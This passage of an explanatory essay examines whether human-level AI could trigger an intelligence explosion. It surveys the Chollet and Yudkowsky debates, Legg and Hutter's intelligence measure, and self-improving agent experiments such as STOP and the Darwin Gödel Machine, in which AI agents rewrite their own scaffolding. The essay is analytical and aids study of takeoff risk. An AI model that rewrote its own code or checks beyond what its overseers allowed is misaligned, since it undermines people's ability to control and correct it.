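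Vinding thinks that even Intel is too small a unit to consider on its own, because a company of that size contributes only modestly to the world economy and depends on it entirely. In his view, new tools have always come from the whole collection of existing tools, with human ingenuity as one component among many, and machines that build machines are a familiar part of economic life.

Tim Tyler, in *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*, goes further and claims that the explosion has already started. He argues that Good was wrong to make it depend on an ultraintelligent machine, since it requires only an intelligent system that can modify its own algorithm. Tyler thinks the "man-machine symbiosis" is already such a system. When he began programming, he wrote machine code by hand and had 32 kilobytes of memory, most of it taken up by the screen. By the time he wrote the essay, compilers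 and other tools managed memory, found errors and rearranged code automatically.

He answers the point about unchanging brains by arguing that networks of people and machines, rather than individual brains, design today's machines, and that both the networks and the machines are improving. He expects people to withdraw from the process gradually, reviewing machine-written code less and less often as they come to trust it, so he sees no reason to expect a sudden acceleration at the end.

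Yudkowsky and Tyler argued about this online. Tyler had worked on tools that rearrange code, and he said their ability to analyze programs had built up in thousands or even millions of tiny steps. Somebody replied that the machines had not written the code for any of those steps. This seems to be the weak point in Tyler's case, because people still invented the tools, even as the tools took over a growing share of routine programming. Yudkowsky accepted that humanity is exploding relative to the rest of the biosphere, but he wanted to reserve the word "explosion" for things that move very fast relative to us. By Tyler's own account, the explosion he described does not move that fast.

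François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, agrees in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* that civilisation has long been a recursively self-improving system, but he draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He thinks its progress has been roughly linear, and that better brains will not change this any more than earlier aids to intelligence did. Yudkowsky answered him passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by MIRI, the research institute where he works.

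#### Are brains the bottleneck?

Chollet argues that our ability to solve problems lies mainly in external tools such as books, mathematics and computers, and that brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. If one part of a system improves itself, other parts start to hold it back.

Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers whose brains run a thousand times faster and who have computers but no new physics or biology experiments. He expects their progress to speed up by perhaps a factor of 50, which would fit ten years of research into about ten weeks. The speedup would be less than 1,000 because they would have to wait for their own experiments. He thinks computers a thousand times faster would speed up present-day researchers by at most a factor of 5. These figures are guesses, but it is hard to believe that researchers who think a thousand times faster would make no difference.

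Vinding makes a more careful version of Chollet's point. He doubts that human software engineers are by far the main bottleneck. Even if they were, he adds, a million times as many agents writing software would soon run into other bottlenecks, such as energy and hardware production. The question would then be whether the whole economy can grow explosively. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's case against the singularity compares such limits to the neck of a bottle, which restricts how fast liquid can leave however wide the rest of the bottle is.

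The two positions are compatible. Yudkowsky's factor of 50 already includes a large loss to bottlenecks, and Vinding's argument allows for considerable acceleration before the next bottleneck limits it. Vinding also accepts that the growth rate of the world economy has risen sharply in the past, though he thinks recent trends in economic growth and hardware give some reason to doubt that it will rise sharply again. They disagree about how much acceleration is possible between one bottleneck and the next. The history of civilisation doesn't settle this, because nobody has ever removed the human bottleneck.

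#### Has progress been linear?

Chollet says that physics made about as much progress from 1950 to 2000 as from 1900 to 1950, and that medicine has improved linearly on most measures for decades. He also claims that no complex system in the real world multiplies itself by a constant factor at each step. Yudkowsky replies that world output refutes this, since the economy has grown exponentially despite every bottleneck. He writes that an economy unable to get around bottlenecks would have run out of wheat in 1200.

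That answers the general claim but not the one about science. Yudkowsky broadly agrees with Chollet about science's recent history. He blames bureaucracy, which he would not expect to hold back a single unified agent, and adds that every new person has to learn everything from scratch, whereas an AI could copy what it knows. Both explanations are plausible, but he tests neither. In AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet*, Chollet adds that the growing number of scientific papers measures how many resources science consumes, not how much it achieves. If he is right, science has needed much more effort to keep making discoveries of the same importance. Anyone who expects AI researchers to cause an intelligence explosion has to account for this rising effort, even if bureaucracy would not slow those researchers down.

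#### Can one mind outdo a civilisation?

Chollet's last main argument is that no individual could build a superhuman AI. He thinks it will take a civilisation, so the resulting AI will not be able to build a better one alone either.

Yudkowsky points out that after three days of playing Go against itself, DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero surpassed the understanding of the game that human players had built up over many generations. He also mentions a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves online. This suggests that large groups of people don't combine their thinking very efficiently when they can only communicate by talking.

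Both examples show that Chollet's inference is not valid in general, but they are weaker evidence about AI research. A Go program can play millions of games cheaply and find out immediately who won each one, but a new idea about AI may need an expensive experiment with an ambiguous result. Chess is also difficult to divide among many people, whereas researchers can try different ideas in parallel. Yudkowsky claims to have shown only that Chollet has not ruled out an explosion, not that one will happen.

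He calls the more general mistake he sees in Chollet's essay "precedented, therefore harmless". He compares it to not worrying about a supernova because we already have thermonuclear weapons, which also produce great heat by fusing light elements. Putting two things in the same category does not make them equally fast or dangerous. This is a fair reply to Chollet, who infers what AI will do from what civilisation has done. But Hanson's earlier point about abstractions also applies, because putting an AI's feedback loop in its own category would not show that it will be faster.

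### The part of the loop that stayed the same

The compiler, Engelbart's tools and Intel are all good evidence that feedback need not cause explosive growth. A mathematical example supports the same conclusion. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) considers a machine whose rate of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence. The machine improves faster as it gets smarter, but at a million times some baseline intelligence it would improve only twice as fast as at a thousand times. Its growth would be barely more than linear. CITP finds it plausible that designing machines has diminishing returns of this kind, as chess does, but does not claim to know.

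So Good's "unquestionably" was too strong. These cases are weaker evidence that AI at parity with humans would not cause an explosion. A compiler does not invent optimisations, and a faster compiler does not make the people who invent them any cleverer. Engelbart's users could edit text more easily but still had to think of what to write. Intel's engineers got better simulations every few years, but doubling a chip's speed did not double the speed of their thinking, and Intel could not copy its engineers as it could copy software.

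Civilisation is a partial exception. Better farming and medicine produced more people, some of whom made further discoveries, so in the long run the human part of the loop grew too. But each new contributor took about twenty years to raise and train, and in rich countries further progress no longer leads to larger families. An AI that could do a researcher's work would change the human part of the loop more than any of the tools above, even if it were no more intelligent than the people it replaced.

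This also affects Tyler's prediction of a smooth transition. Suppose that people still do a tenth of the original work in each round of improvement, at their old speed, and that machines do the rest instantly. Progress is then ten times faster. If the human share falls to a hundredth, progress is a hundred times faster. The human share could therefore fall steadily, and most of the acceleration would still come near the end, when people did only the occasional code review. But waiting for experiments and new chips slows progress in the same way as waiting for people. If that takes up another tenth of the original time and AI cannot shorten it, progress will never be more than ten times faster, even when people no longer do any of the work.

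## Describing a person as a function

An AI that took over the human part of Intel's loop, without being any cleverer than the engineers it replaced, would do the same work. One way to make "the same work" precise is to treat a person as a function, a rule that assigns an output to every input. Under the strictest kind of parity, an AI would compute the same function as a competent researcher. This idealisation is useful mostly because it shows how much two systems can still differ when their functions are equal.

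### Turing's human computer

In 1936, when "computer" still meant a person who did calculations, Alan Turing described the computer's next step as a function of the symbols he is looking at and his "state of mind". *Turing and Post on Computability* (Epstein and Carnielli, 1989) reprints the main passages. The computer writes on a strip of paper divided into squares, with one symbol in each. Turing assumes that the computer can take in only a limited number of squares at once and has only finitely many relevant states of mind. In a single step he changes at most one symbol or looks at other squares nearby, and he may also enter a new state of mind. A machine with one internal configuration for each state of mind can make exactly the same moves.

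Turing also gives a version that doesn't mention states of mind. Suppose the computer does only one step at a sitting, then leaves and forgets it. Before leaving, he must write a note with instructions for carrying out the next step and writing the next note. The note and the symbols on the paper then fix the rest of the calculation. Someone else could take his place, provided they could read the note.

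Turing was analysing calculation by rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), such a method must demand "no insight, intuition, or ingenuity" from the person who carries it out. Inventing a new compiler optimisation usually demands all three, so Turing's argument does not establish that a machine could replace a programmer. But Turing describes a worker by what is in front of him and what he does next, without mentioning what he is made of, and a programmer can be described in the same way.

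### Why the history matters

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, extend this kind of description to any agent. The environment sends an observation and a reward, the agent replies with an action, and the cycle repeats. The agent is a function that takes the whole history so far and gives a probability for each possible next action. Legg and Hutter allow this function to be either an algorithm or something no computer could calculate, "or even a human pushing buttons on a keyboard".

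The function gives probabilities because people do not always respond to the same situation in the same way. It takes a person's history as input because people learn. Suppose a teacher asks a pupil on Monday what seven times eight is. The pupil says 54, and the teacher corrects him. On Tuesday he hears the same question and says 56. A function that took only the question as input would have to change overnight to describe this pupil, but one that takes his history can stay the same, because Tuesday's history includes the correction.

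A person who can be described as a fixed function can still improve themselves, because the function already includes everything the person would learn under every possible course of experience. The same is true of an AI that rewrites its own learning algorithm, since its rewrites also follow from its original code and what has happened to it, apart from chance. We therefore cannot tell whether a system's self-improvement is weak or strong from the fact that it is a fixed function.

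Some changes are harder to describe this way. A stroke or the chemical effect of a stimulant alters what a person will do next, but neither reaches the person as an observation. We have to either count the stroke or the pill as an input or say that a different function now describes the person.

### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter use this framework to give every agent a single score. Their informal definition of intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and the formal version is:

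Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, the function from histories to actions.
- μ is one environment, such as a game or a puzzle. It is also a function, which gives the probability of each observation and reward after any history.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
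- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence, a weighted sum of how well it does everywhere.

Each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, gets a very low score, since chess is one fairly complex environment and Deep Blue is useless in all the others. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher.

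The weights come from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Legg and Hutter want agents that follow this principle to do well on average. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring intelligence by the quality of decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for this particular formula.

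Nobody can compute an agent's exact score, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable" and say this makes it hard to turn into a practical test. The scores also depend on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the descriptions. A description that is short on one machine may be longer on another, so changing the machine can reverse the ranking of two agents. Legg and Hutter expect this to matter little for highly intelligent agents if the reference machine is simple, though they admit they have no elegant solution.

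Legg and Hutter don't know how well a human would score on their formula. People should quickly notice the pattern in a very simple environment, but much of the brain is specialised for information from human senses, and they wonder whether some learning algorithms might do better. The formula therefore doesn't give a definite value for "human-level".

It also takes only behaviour into account. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in an impossibly large table, and he denied that it would be intelligent. Legg and Hutter reply that they do not care how an agent works if it succeeds in a wide range of environments. They leave efficiency out of the definition for a similar reason. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller.

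They also leave out speed, since the environment always waits for the agent's next move. An agent that thinks for a second before each move gets the same score as one that thinks for a year, if they make the same moves. The score does depend on how quickly an agent learns, but this is measured in turns rather than hours. Leaving out speed seems reasonable for a definition of intelligence, but for predicting a takeoff, the number of moves an agent makes in a year is at least as important as their quality.

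### The programmer as an improver

We can describe a programmer with a narrower function, which takes a goal and a program and returns a program meant to serve the goal better. In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) write this function as *s*′ = *I*(*u*, *s*, *L*), where *I* is the improver, *u* is a scoring function that represents the goal, *s* is the existing program, *L* is a language model the improver can call, and *s*′ is the new program.

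If the improver is itself a program, it can go in the place of *s*. It then needs a goal of its own, so Zelikman and colleagues give the improver a set of test tasks and average the scores of the programs it returns. If we call this average *û*, the first two rounds are:

*I*₁ = *I*₀(*û*, *I*₀, *L*)

*I*₂ = *I*₁(*û*, *I*₁, *L*)

The new improver does the work in the second round. If the original improver had done it, the second line would be *I*₀(*û*, *I*₁, *L*). That would describe ordinary engineering, where the product improves but the engineer doesn't change.

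A human programmer cannot take the first step, because there is no text of her to put in the second slot. She can put in her compiler, her notes or her company's testing system, and all of these may help her later, but she is still *I*₀ with better inputs. An uploaded programmer would have the text, although she might not understand it.

If an AI has strict parity with its programmer, meaning that it computes the same function as she does, then on the first round it makes exactly the improvement to its code that she would have made. They differ from the second round, when the improved AI can do the programming, while she is still the same programmer. The AI can become better than her this way only if a designer can build something better than itself.

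### The Self-Taught Optimizer

Zelikman and colleagues started the loop with a very simple improver, which asked GPT-4 for several improved versions of a program, scored them and returned the best. They then had the improver improve its own code, and repeated this with each new version. The language model stayed the same throughout, and only the program around it, known as scaffolding, changed.

The main test task was to work out which bits in a ten-bit string determine its label, using examples in which some labels are wrong. With GPT-4, the improvers found better solutions after one to three rounds of self-improvement, averaged over five runs. GPT-4 proposed several established search methods for the new scaffolding, such as genetic algorithms, which combine and mutate the best solutions so far. With GPT-3.5 or Mixtral, two weaker models, the same procedure made the results worse. So the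 loop does not guarantee progress, and whether the results improved depended on the language model, which stayed fixed throughout.

The researchers also tested one of the better improvers, taken after four rounds, on five tasks that had not been used to develop it.

| Average score on a new task | First improver | After self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfying random logical formulas | 21.2% | 75.1% |
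| Finding the relevant bits, with no wrong labels | 59.3% | 81.7% |
| Dividing a network in two, cutting as many links as possible | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| A string-manipulation puzzle | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.6% | 22.1% |

The gains are large on every task but the last, which suggests that the improver had got better at improving programs in general. But Zelikman and colleagues picked an improver that had done well, so the gains are not typical. They also point out that an improver can get better at other tasks without getting better at improving itself. They do not call this full recursive self-improvement, because the language model stays the same.

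### The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program proposed in 2003, can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite will improve its expected results. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) consider such proofs impossible in practice and test each change on programming problems instead.

Their system starts with one coding agent, which consists of the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. It then repeats three steps 80 times:

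1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent goes through records of its own attempts at test problems, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code.
3. The resulting agent attempts the test problems. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The best agent solved 50.0 percent of the researchers' sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source software, compared with 20.0 percent for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The best agent had scored 38.0 percent on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, so part of the gain didn't carry over to the full set. The agent developed on SWE-bench also solved 28.9 percent of Polyglot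 without further changes, which is harder to explain as luck or as tuning to one test.

Most of the new features are familiar from human programming. The agents learned to edit a few lines instead of replacing a whole file, to make several attempts at a problem, and to have a model choose the best attempt. The final SWE-bench agent did about as well as the best human-designed open-source agent, but not as well as the best commercial ones. The run took about two weeks.

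In one comparison, the original agent made all the modifications, as in *I*₀(*û*, *I*₁, *L*). The results improved at first but soon levelled off, whereas agents that modified themselves kept improving. This is some of the most direct evidence that feeding improvements back into the improver matters. In another comparison, Zhang and colleagues kept only the latest agent instead of the archive, so a single bad modification could hold back everything after it. The best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored lower than their own parents.

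The language model was again fixed, and so were the rules for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues later ran the first and best agents with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The first agent scored 19.0 percent and the best one 59.5 percent, so the better scaffolding still helped with a different model. But the best agent's rise from 50.0 to 59.5 percent came from the new model, which Anthropic had trained and the loop could not have produced.

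Several later systems change how the search works. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes as a successor, judges an agent by its descendants' performance as well as its own score. This addresses Zelikman and colleagues' observation that a good problem solver may be a poor self-improver. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a proof that, under certain assumptions, a perfect measure of this kind would be enough to simulate Schmidhuber's original machine. Nobody has a perfect measure, since it would require knowing how the descendants turn out. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the procedure for making modifications can itself be modified in Hyperagents, another 2026 system.

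In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) let an agent learn from its attempts at several tasks at once, or from how an agent in another line of descent handled the same task. They prove that this speeds up progress if the effects of different changes add up. Hanson's comparison between minds and cities is a reason to doubt that the effects always add up, since one change can undermine another when the parts of a system depend on each other.

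*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists the scores these projects have reported. On a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine solved 34 (56.7 percent) and the Mendel Gödel Machine solved 47 (78.3 percent). These scores aren't directly comparable with each other or with the original 50.0 percent, because the projects used different language models and the original score came from a different sample of tasks. The Mendel Gödel Machine ran on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a much newer model than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without a comparison on the same model, we can't tell how much of the increase came from better self-improvement and how much from the people who trained the model.

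### A human who consults copies

Outside thought experiments, programmers don't improve tools alone. In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2016), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a way to combine many people into one function. HCH is a recursive acronym for the title. A person receives a question and can ask further questions before answering it. Copies of the same person answer those questions, and they can consult copies too, and so on. If *h* is the function that describes the person, then HCH(*q*) = *h*(*q*, HCH).

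Any real version would have to limit the number of levels. If each person asks ten questions and this continues for three levels, answering the original question takes 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 sittings. This resembles Turing's forgetful computer, who also passes on short notes between sittings, but here the work branches into a tree.

Christiano was interested in whether such a tree could be much more capable than a person and still reflect that person's judgement. In one sense, it can clearly be more capable. People who can follow rules could carry out a chess program by hand, each doing a small part of the calculation, and beat any one of them playing unaided. This would be slow, since a billion operations at one per second would take a single person about 32 years.

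In this example, though, whoever wrote the chess program supplied the ingenuity, and it is much less clear whether the copies could come up with it themselves. Optimists about HCH think that hard intellectual work consists of smaller pieces, each of which a person could do after reading a short explanation. Sceptics answer that a mathematician needs years to develop a feel for her subject and can't put it into a note for somebody who has an hour. If the sceptics are right, adding copies produces more answers of the kind one person could find in an hour, but not the insights that depend on years of study.

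Experiments with language models give some idea of what happens when tasks are split up. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) trained a model to summarise short passages, then groups of those summaries, until it had summarised the whole book. The results were sensible, but they matched the quality of human summaries for only about 5 percent of the books. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Ansh Radhakrishnan and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) had a model answer simpler subquestions separately. The model's stated reasoning reflected more faithfully how it reached its answers, but its accuracy improved less than when it reasoned step by step in one place.

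In these cases, splitting up a task made it more manageable or easier to check, but somewhat reduced quality. The experiments used language models instead of people, and their trees were far smaller than the ones Christiano imagined, so they do not settle what a large tree of humans could do. They do offer some support for the sceptic's point about lost context.

### The same function on different terms

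Suppose a programmer takes a day to improve a piece of software and nobody can copy her. Now suppose a program computes exactly the same function, so it makes the same improvement when given the same software, but it takes an hour and can run in a thousand copies. By Legg and Hutter's measure the two are equally intelligent, even though the program could get much more done.

| Time needed | Programmer | One copy of the program | A thousand copies |
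|---|---|---|---|
| 24 tasks, each needing the result of the last | 24 days | 1 day | 1 day |
| 1,000 independent tasks | 1,000 days | about 42 days | 1 hour |

Copies don't help with the first row, where only speed matters, but they matter far more than speed in the second. Research is a mix of the two, and there is separate evidence on how much adding researchers speeds it up.

If the function always gives the same output for the same input, a thousand identical copies working on one problem will all make the same suggestion, so they need different assignments or some randomness. Randomness can help a lot. If the programmer has a 1 percent chance of finding a certain improvement in a day's work, a thousand copies that each have an independent 1 percent chance will almost certainly find it, provided that somebody can recognise it among the failures. A group that picks out its best attempt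 no longer computes the same function as one member. The first improver in Zelikman and colleagues' experiment already relied on this when it asked for several versions and kept the highest-scoring one.

Cost determines how many copies people will run. If running the program for an hour costs as much as the programmer earns in a year, it will probably have little practical use.

Access to its own code matters in a different way, because it lets the program test changes to itself on a copy, as the uploaded programmer can. A successful change may give the program a better function, and then it and the programmer are no longer equal.

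If the same function describes an AI and a person, the AI would answer a single question no better than the person, given the same information. But this doesn't determine how much the AI would get done over years of work, which is what matters for the objection from human history.

### Body, tools and society

One might object that a programmer has no function of her own, since she can do very little without her computer, documentation, colleagues and sleep. Chollet similarly argues that our problem-solving ability lies mainly outside the brain. Zhang and colleagues' results also fit this view quite well, as the same language model solved either 20 or 50 percent of the problems, depending on the scaffolding around it.

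The usual reply is to count these things as inputs. A compiler's error message is an observation, and so is a colleague's advice or a page of documentation. Tiredness can be part of the function if we draw the boundary around the whole body. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) divides software similarly, treating the Darwin Gödel Machine's code and archive as the part that changes, and the language model, code repositories and test results as outside resources.

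This reply saves the definition, but the objection still matters in practice. An AI with the same function as a programmer would respond as she does to the same inputs, but without her colleagues or test equipment it would receive different inputs and so would not match her results. Where we draw the boundary also affects what copying achieves. If the programmer depends on advice from a senior colleague, a thousand copies of her will all have to wait for that one person. Copying the colleague as well removes that delay, though all the copies may still have to share the same computers.

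## Whether a designer can build something better than itself

An AI that computes the same function as its programmer can surpass her by rewriting its own code only if a designer can build something better than itself. Some writers have offered short proofs that this is impossible. David Chalmers thinks it is possible and could happen repeatedly. He gives one reason why human-level AI would soon lead to something better, and another for why the improvement would continue.

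### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, defines three levels of machine intelligence. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument runs:

1. Equivalence: there will be AI before long.
2. Extension: if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
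3. Amplification: if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

In Chalmers's argument, "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so AI++ could arrive half a century after AI and still fit the argument. He also qualifies every line with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create others, such as a war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to continue.

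Chalmers supports the equivalence premise mainly by arguing that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to simulate it. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should produce it much faster. The objection based on human beings doesn't challenge this premise, because it concerns what human-level AI would do once it existed.

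Extension covers a wider range than it may seem to, from the intelligence of an average person to beyond that of the cleverest. A competent AI researcher's level falls somewhere in between.

### Extending the method

Chalmers calls a method of building AI extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Engineers who reach AI through machine learning can probably improve the learning algorithm or let the learning run longer. Those who reach it through artificial evolution can run more generations. Either way, the people who built the AI could get to AI+ by doing more of what they were already doing, without any help from the AI.

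Some methods of creating intelligence are not extendible, meaning that improving the method doesn't produce greater intelligence. Chalmers observes that biological reproduction, the usual way of producing human-level intelligence, is one of these, since getting better at it would not make our babies geniuses. Brain emulation has a similar problem, because once a simulated brain behaves like the original, making the simulation more accurate won't make it smarter. He expects emulated brains to help in other ways, for example by running on faster hardware while they look for an extendible method.

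The objection based on the human case has a strong answer. People have always had human-level intellect, but they never had an improvable method of making new intellects. A human-level AI would probably come out of such a method, which its makers would have been improving until they reached that level.

Chalmers considers two reasons that designers might get stuck at human-level intelligence. Humans may sit on a local peak, with no easy path to anything more intelligent, or our ability to create intelligence may happen to run out at exactly our own level. He finds neither very plausible, but one version of the worry deserves more weight than he gives it. A system that learns by imitating human work may stall near the level of the best examples, since none of them show how to do better. Its makers would then need another source of improvement, such as a test that doesn't depend on human performance.

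### Can a program write a more complex program?

Matt Mahoney, a programmer who works on data compression, collected arguments for and against recursive self-improvement (RSI) on the SL4 mailing list in *Is there a model for RSI?* (2008). Two of them would rule it out for any AI, including one that matches or surpasses humans. One is that a program cannot output another program of greater algorithmic complexity. The other is that an agent able to produce or test a more intelligent agent would already be that intelligent.

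The algorithmic complexity of a program *p*, written K(*p*), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints *p* and then stops. Legg and Hutter use the same K to weight their environments. A file of a million zeros has very low complexity, because a one-line program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits, because there is no shorter way to write it down.

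Suppose that *p* runs without any input and prints a program *q*. Then:

K(*q*) ≤ K(*p*) + *c*

This holds because we can describe *q* by giving the shortest description of *p* and adding "now run it". The added instruction has a fixed length, *c*, whatever the two programs are. So Mahoney's claim is correct apart from a constant. But if *p* also reads an input *x*, the bound becomes:

K(*q*) ≤ K(*p*) + K(*x*) + *c*

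(This form of the bound assumes programs that mark their own end; otherwise it needs a small extra term.) The input could be a library, the results of an experiment or a large part of the internet. AI systems and people take in such material all the time. Mahoney asked whether agents could improve without any outside information about how to do it, a much stricter condition than a takeoff requires.

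Mahoney later built a formal model, which Yampolskiy describes in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*. In the model, each program in a series prints a successor that does better at a fixed goal. Mahoney proved that the complexity of the *n*th program grows no faster than log *n*, because anyone who has the first program needs only the number *n* to recreate the *n*th by running the loop. Writing down a million takes about 20 bits, so a million rounds of improvement add about 20 bits of complexity.

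Yampolskiy concludes that such systems could gain very little knowledge. This is plainly true in some cases. Suppose a program's goal is to print large numbers, and it prints its generation number plus the time it has been running. Its successor is a copy with the generation number raised by one. This series improves forever, but only the generation number changes.

Other systems can gain much ability within the same bound, because complexity doesn't measure ability. A string of random bits has about as much complexity as its length allows, but it can't do anything. A program that plays chess perfectly could fit on a page. It would follow every legal continuation to the end of the game and pick the best move. No computer could ever finish the calculation, but K ignores running time. The best chess programs people can use are much longer and play less than perfectly, but they find good moves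 within minutes.

AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind, started with the rules of chess and a learning procedure, and reached a superhuman level within hours by playing against itself. We could recreate the finished player from the original program and a record of its random choices, so by Mahoney's measure almost all the information in it came from its programmers and those random choices. Yet it plays far better than its programmers do. Computation turned what the rules already implied into something the program could use during a game.

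The AI researcher Selmer Bringsjord claims that an ordinary computer can never create a machine able to compute what no ordinary computer can, so it can never reach AI++. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers answers that mice, apes and Einstein may all belong to the same computational class, in which case AI++ could belong to it too. He also points out that the limit covers only what a machine can make from its own resources and digital inputs. If nature contains processes that no computer can reproduce, a machine could perhaps build something out of them.

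### Chess programs that beat their authors

Mahoney also argues that testing for a smarter agent requires being that smart. Yampolskiy makes a related but more formal argument, a proof by contradiction. Suppose a program cannot solve a certain problem, but then rewrites itself and solves it. The rewriting was part of how it solved the problem, so it was able to solve it from the start, which contradicts the assumption.

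The word "able" has two meanings in this proof, and chess shows the difference. Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (1950) mentions that a chess machine "might well defeat the program designer". Suppose a designer writes down a rule: look two moves ahead for each side, count the pieces, and choose the move that leaves you best off against the best replies. With about 30 legal moves in each position, she would have to evaluate 30⁴, or 810,000, positions, which would take more than nine days without sleep at one per second. A computer that evaluates a million positions per second finds the same move in under a second.

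So she is able to play as well as her program if she has nine days, but she loses in an actual game. If "able" includes anything she could do by first building a machine, Yampolskiy's proof is valid, but it doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion. In that sense, people were already "able" to beat every grandmaster before they had written any chess programs, and human-level AI is already "able" to do whatever its most distant successors will do.

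Testing is easier still, because the designer can have the new version of her program play the old one a hundred times and count the wins. She needs to know the rules, but the test works even if both versions are far better at chess than she is. She can then improve the program partly by trial and error. If one change in fifty helps, two hundred attempts will include at least one improvement about 98 percent of the time.

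Chess players are unusually easy to compare, because the rules determine who wins. Yampolskiy asks how anyone would compare a system that is better at chess with one that is better at poker, and Mahoney notes that we don't know how to test for an IQ above 200. Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, according to which no program can examine every other program and decide correctly whether it has some interesting property, such as being very intelligent. However, a designer doesn't need to judge every possible program, and can test a particular successor by giving it a thousand problems and a time limit.

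Such tests reveal only the faults they cover. Yampolskiy worries that bugs with no visible effect will build up over many generations, until the system breaks down or starts to misjudge its own successors. This seems a more serious problem than any of the impossibility proofs. It should matter most in research, where an AI may have no quick way to tell a promising idea from a merely plausible one.

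Yampolskiy writes that one may argue human-level ability is not enough, because programmers already have access to their own source code, in the form of DNA, and don't understand how it produces their intelligence. He adds that a system may always be too complex for itself to understand, as a squirrel's brain is for the squirrel. Mahoney's list contains a small argument on the other side. He puts the genetic information behind a human brain at 10⁷ bits and what the brain can learn at 10⁹ bits, which suggests we could memorise our own code, though that wouldn't tell us how it works.

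A designer can often build something without understanding how it works. AlphaZero's designers did not need to know why it preferred one move to another, and evolution produced people without understanding anything. Chalmers gives much the same answer to the engineer Igor Aleksander, who thought that nobody could design a greater-than-human intelligence without a complete psychology of human intelligence.

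Some chess programs play better than the people who wrote them, which refutes the general claim that a designer cannot build something better than itself. But these programs cannot write chess programs, and an intelligence explosion would require a system that is better than its designer at designing.

### McDermott's theorem

The AI researcher Drew McDermott (2012) claims in *Theorem (informal statement)* that no method is extendible in Chalmers's sense unless P = NP.

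Computer scientists use classes of problems, such as P and NP, to describe how hard a problem is in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* explains that a computer can, in principle, settle both whether two numbers have a common factor and whether White has a winning strategy on a chessboard of any size. Euclid's method answers the first question in very few steps, but the chess problem appears far harder.

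A problem is in P if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. It is in NP if we can *check* a proposed solution that quickly. For example, suppose we want to make a logical formula true by choosing which of its 100 variables are true and which are false. We can check one combination quickly, but there are 2¹⁰⁰ of them, about a million trillion trillion. All known methods take impractically long on the worst formulas. This problem is NP-complete, which means that a fast way to solve it would give us a fast way to solve every problem in NP.

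Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, which would mean some solutions are much easier to check than to find. Nobody has proved it, and the blog post *Respect the P v NP Problem* says researchers do not even have a viable approach.

Muehlhauser and Salamon describe how McDermott formalized "extendible method" so that he could prove a theorem about it. At each step, the method has to produce a program that quickly solves all the solvable problems of a certain size in an NP-complete class, and that size has to grow from one step to the next. If the steps took little computation, we could solve a problem of any size by first running enough of them. That would be a fast method for an NP-complete problem, so P would equal NP.

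Muehlhauser and Salamon agree that P probably does not equal NP, but reply that an intelligence explosion doesn't require them to be equal. A program would only have to improve itself until it vastly outperformed humans, who can't quickly solve every large problem of this kind either. Zelikman and colleagues' self-improving program supports this reply, since it got much better at satisfying random logical formulas by searching more cleverly, which doesn't require P to equal NP. Chalmers replies that extendibility only has to get us from AI to AI+, for which "small finite extendibility is enough".

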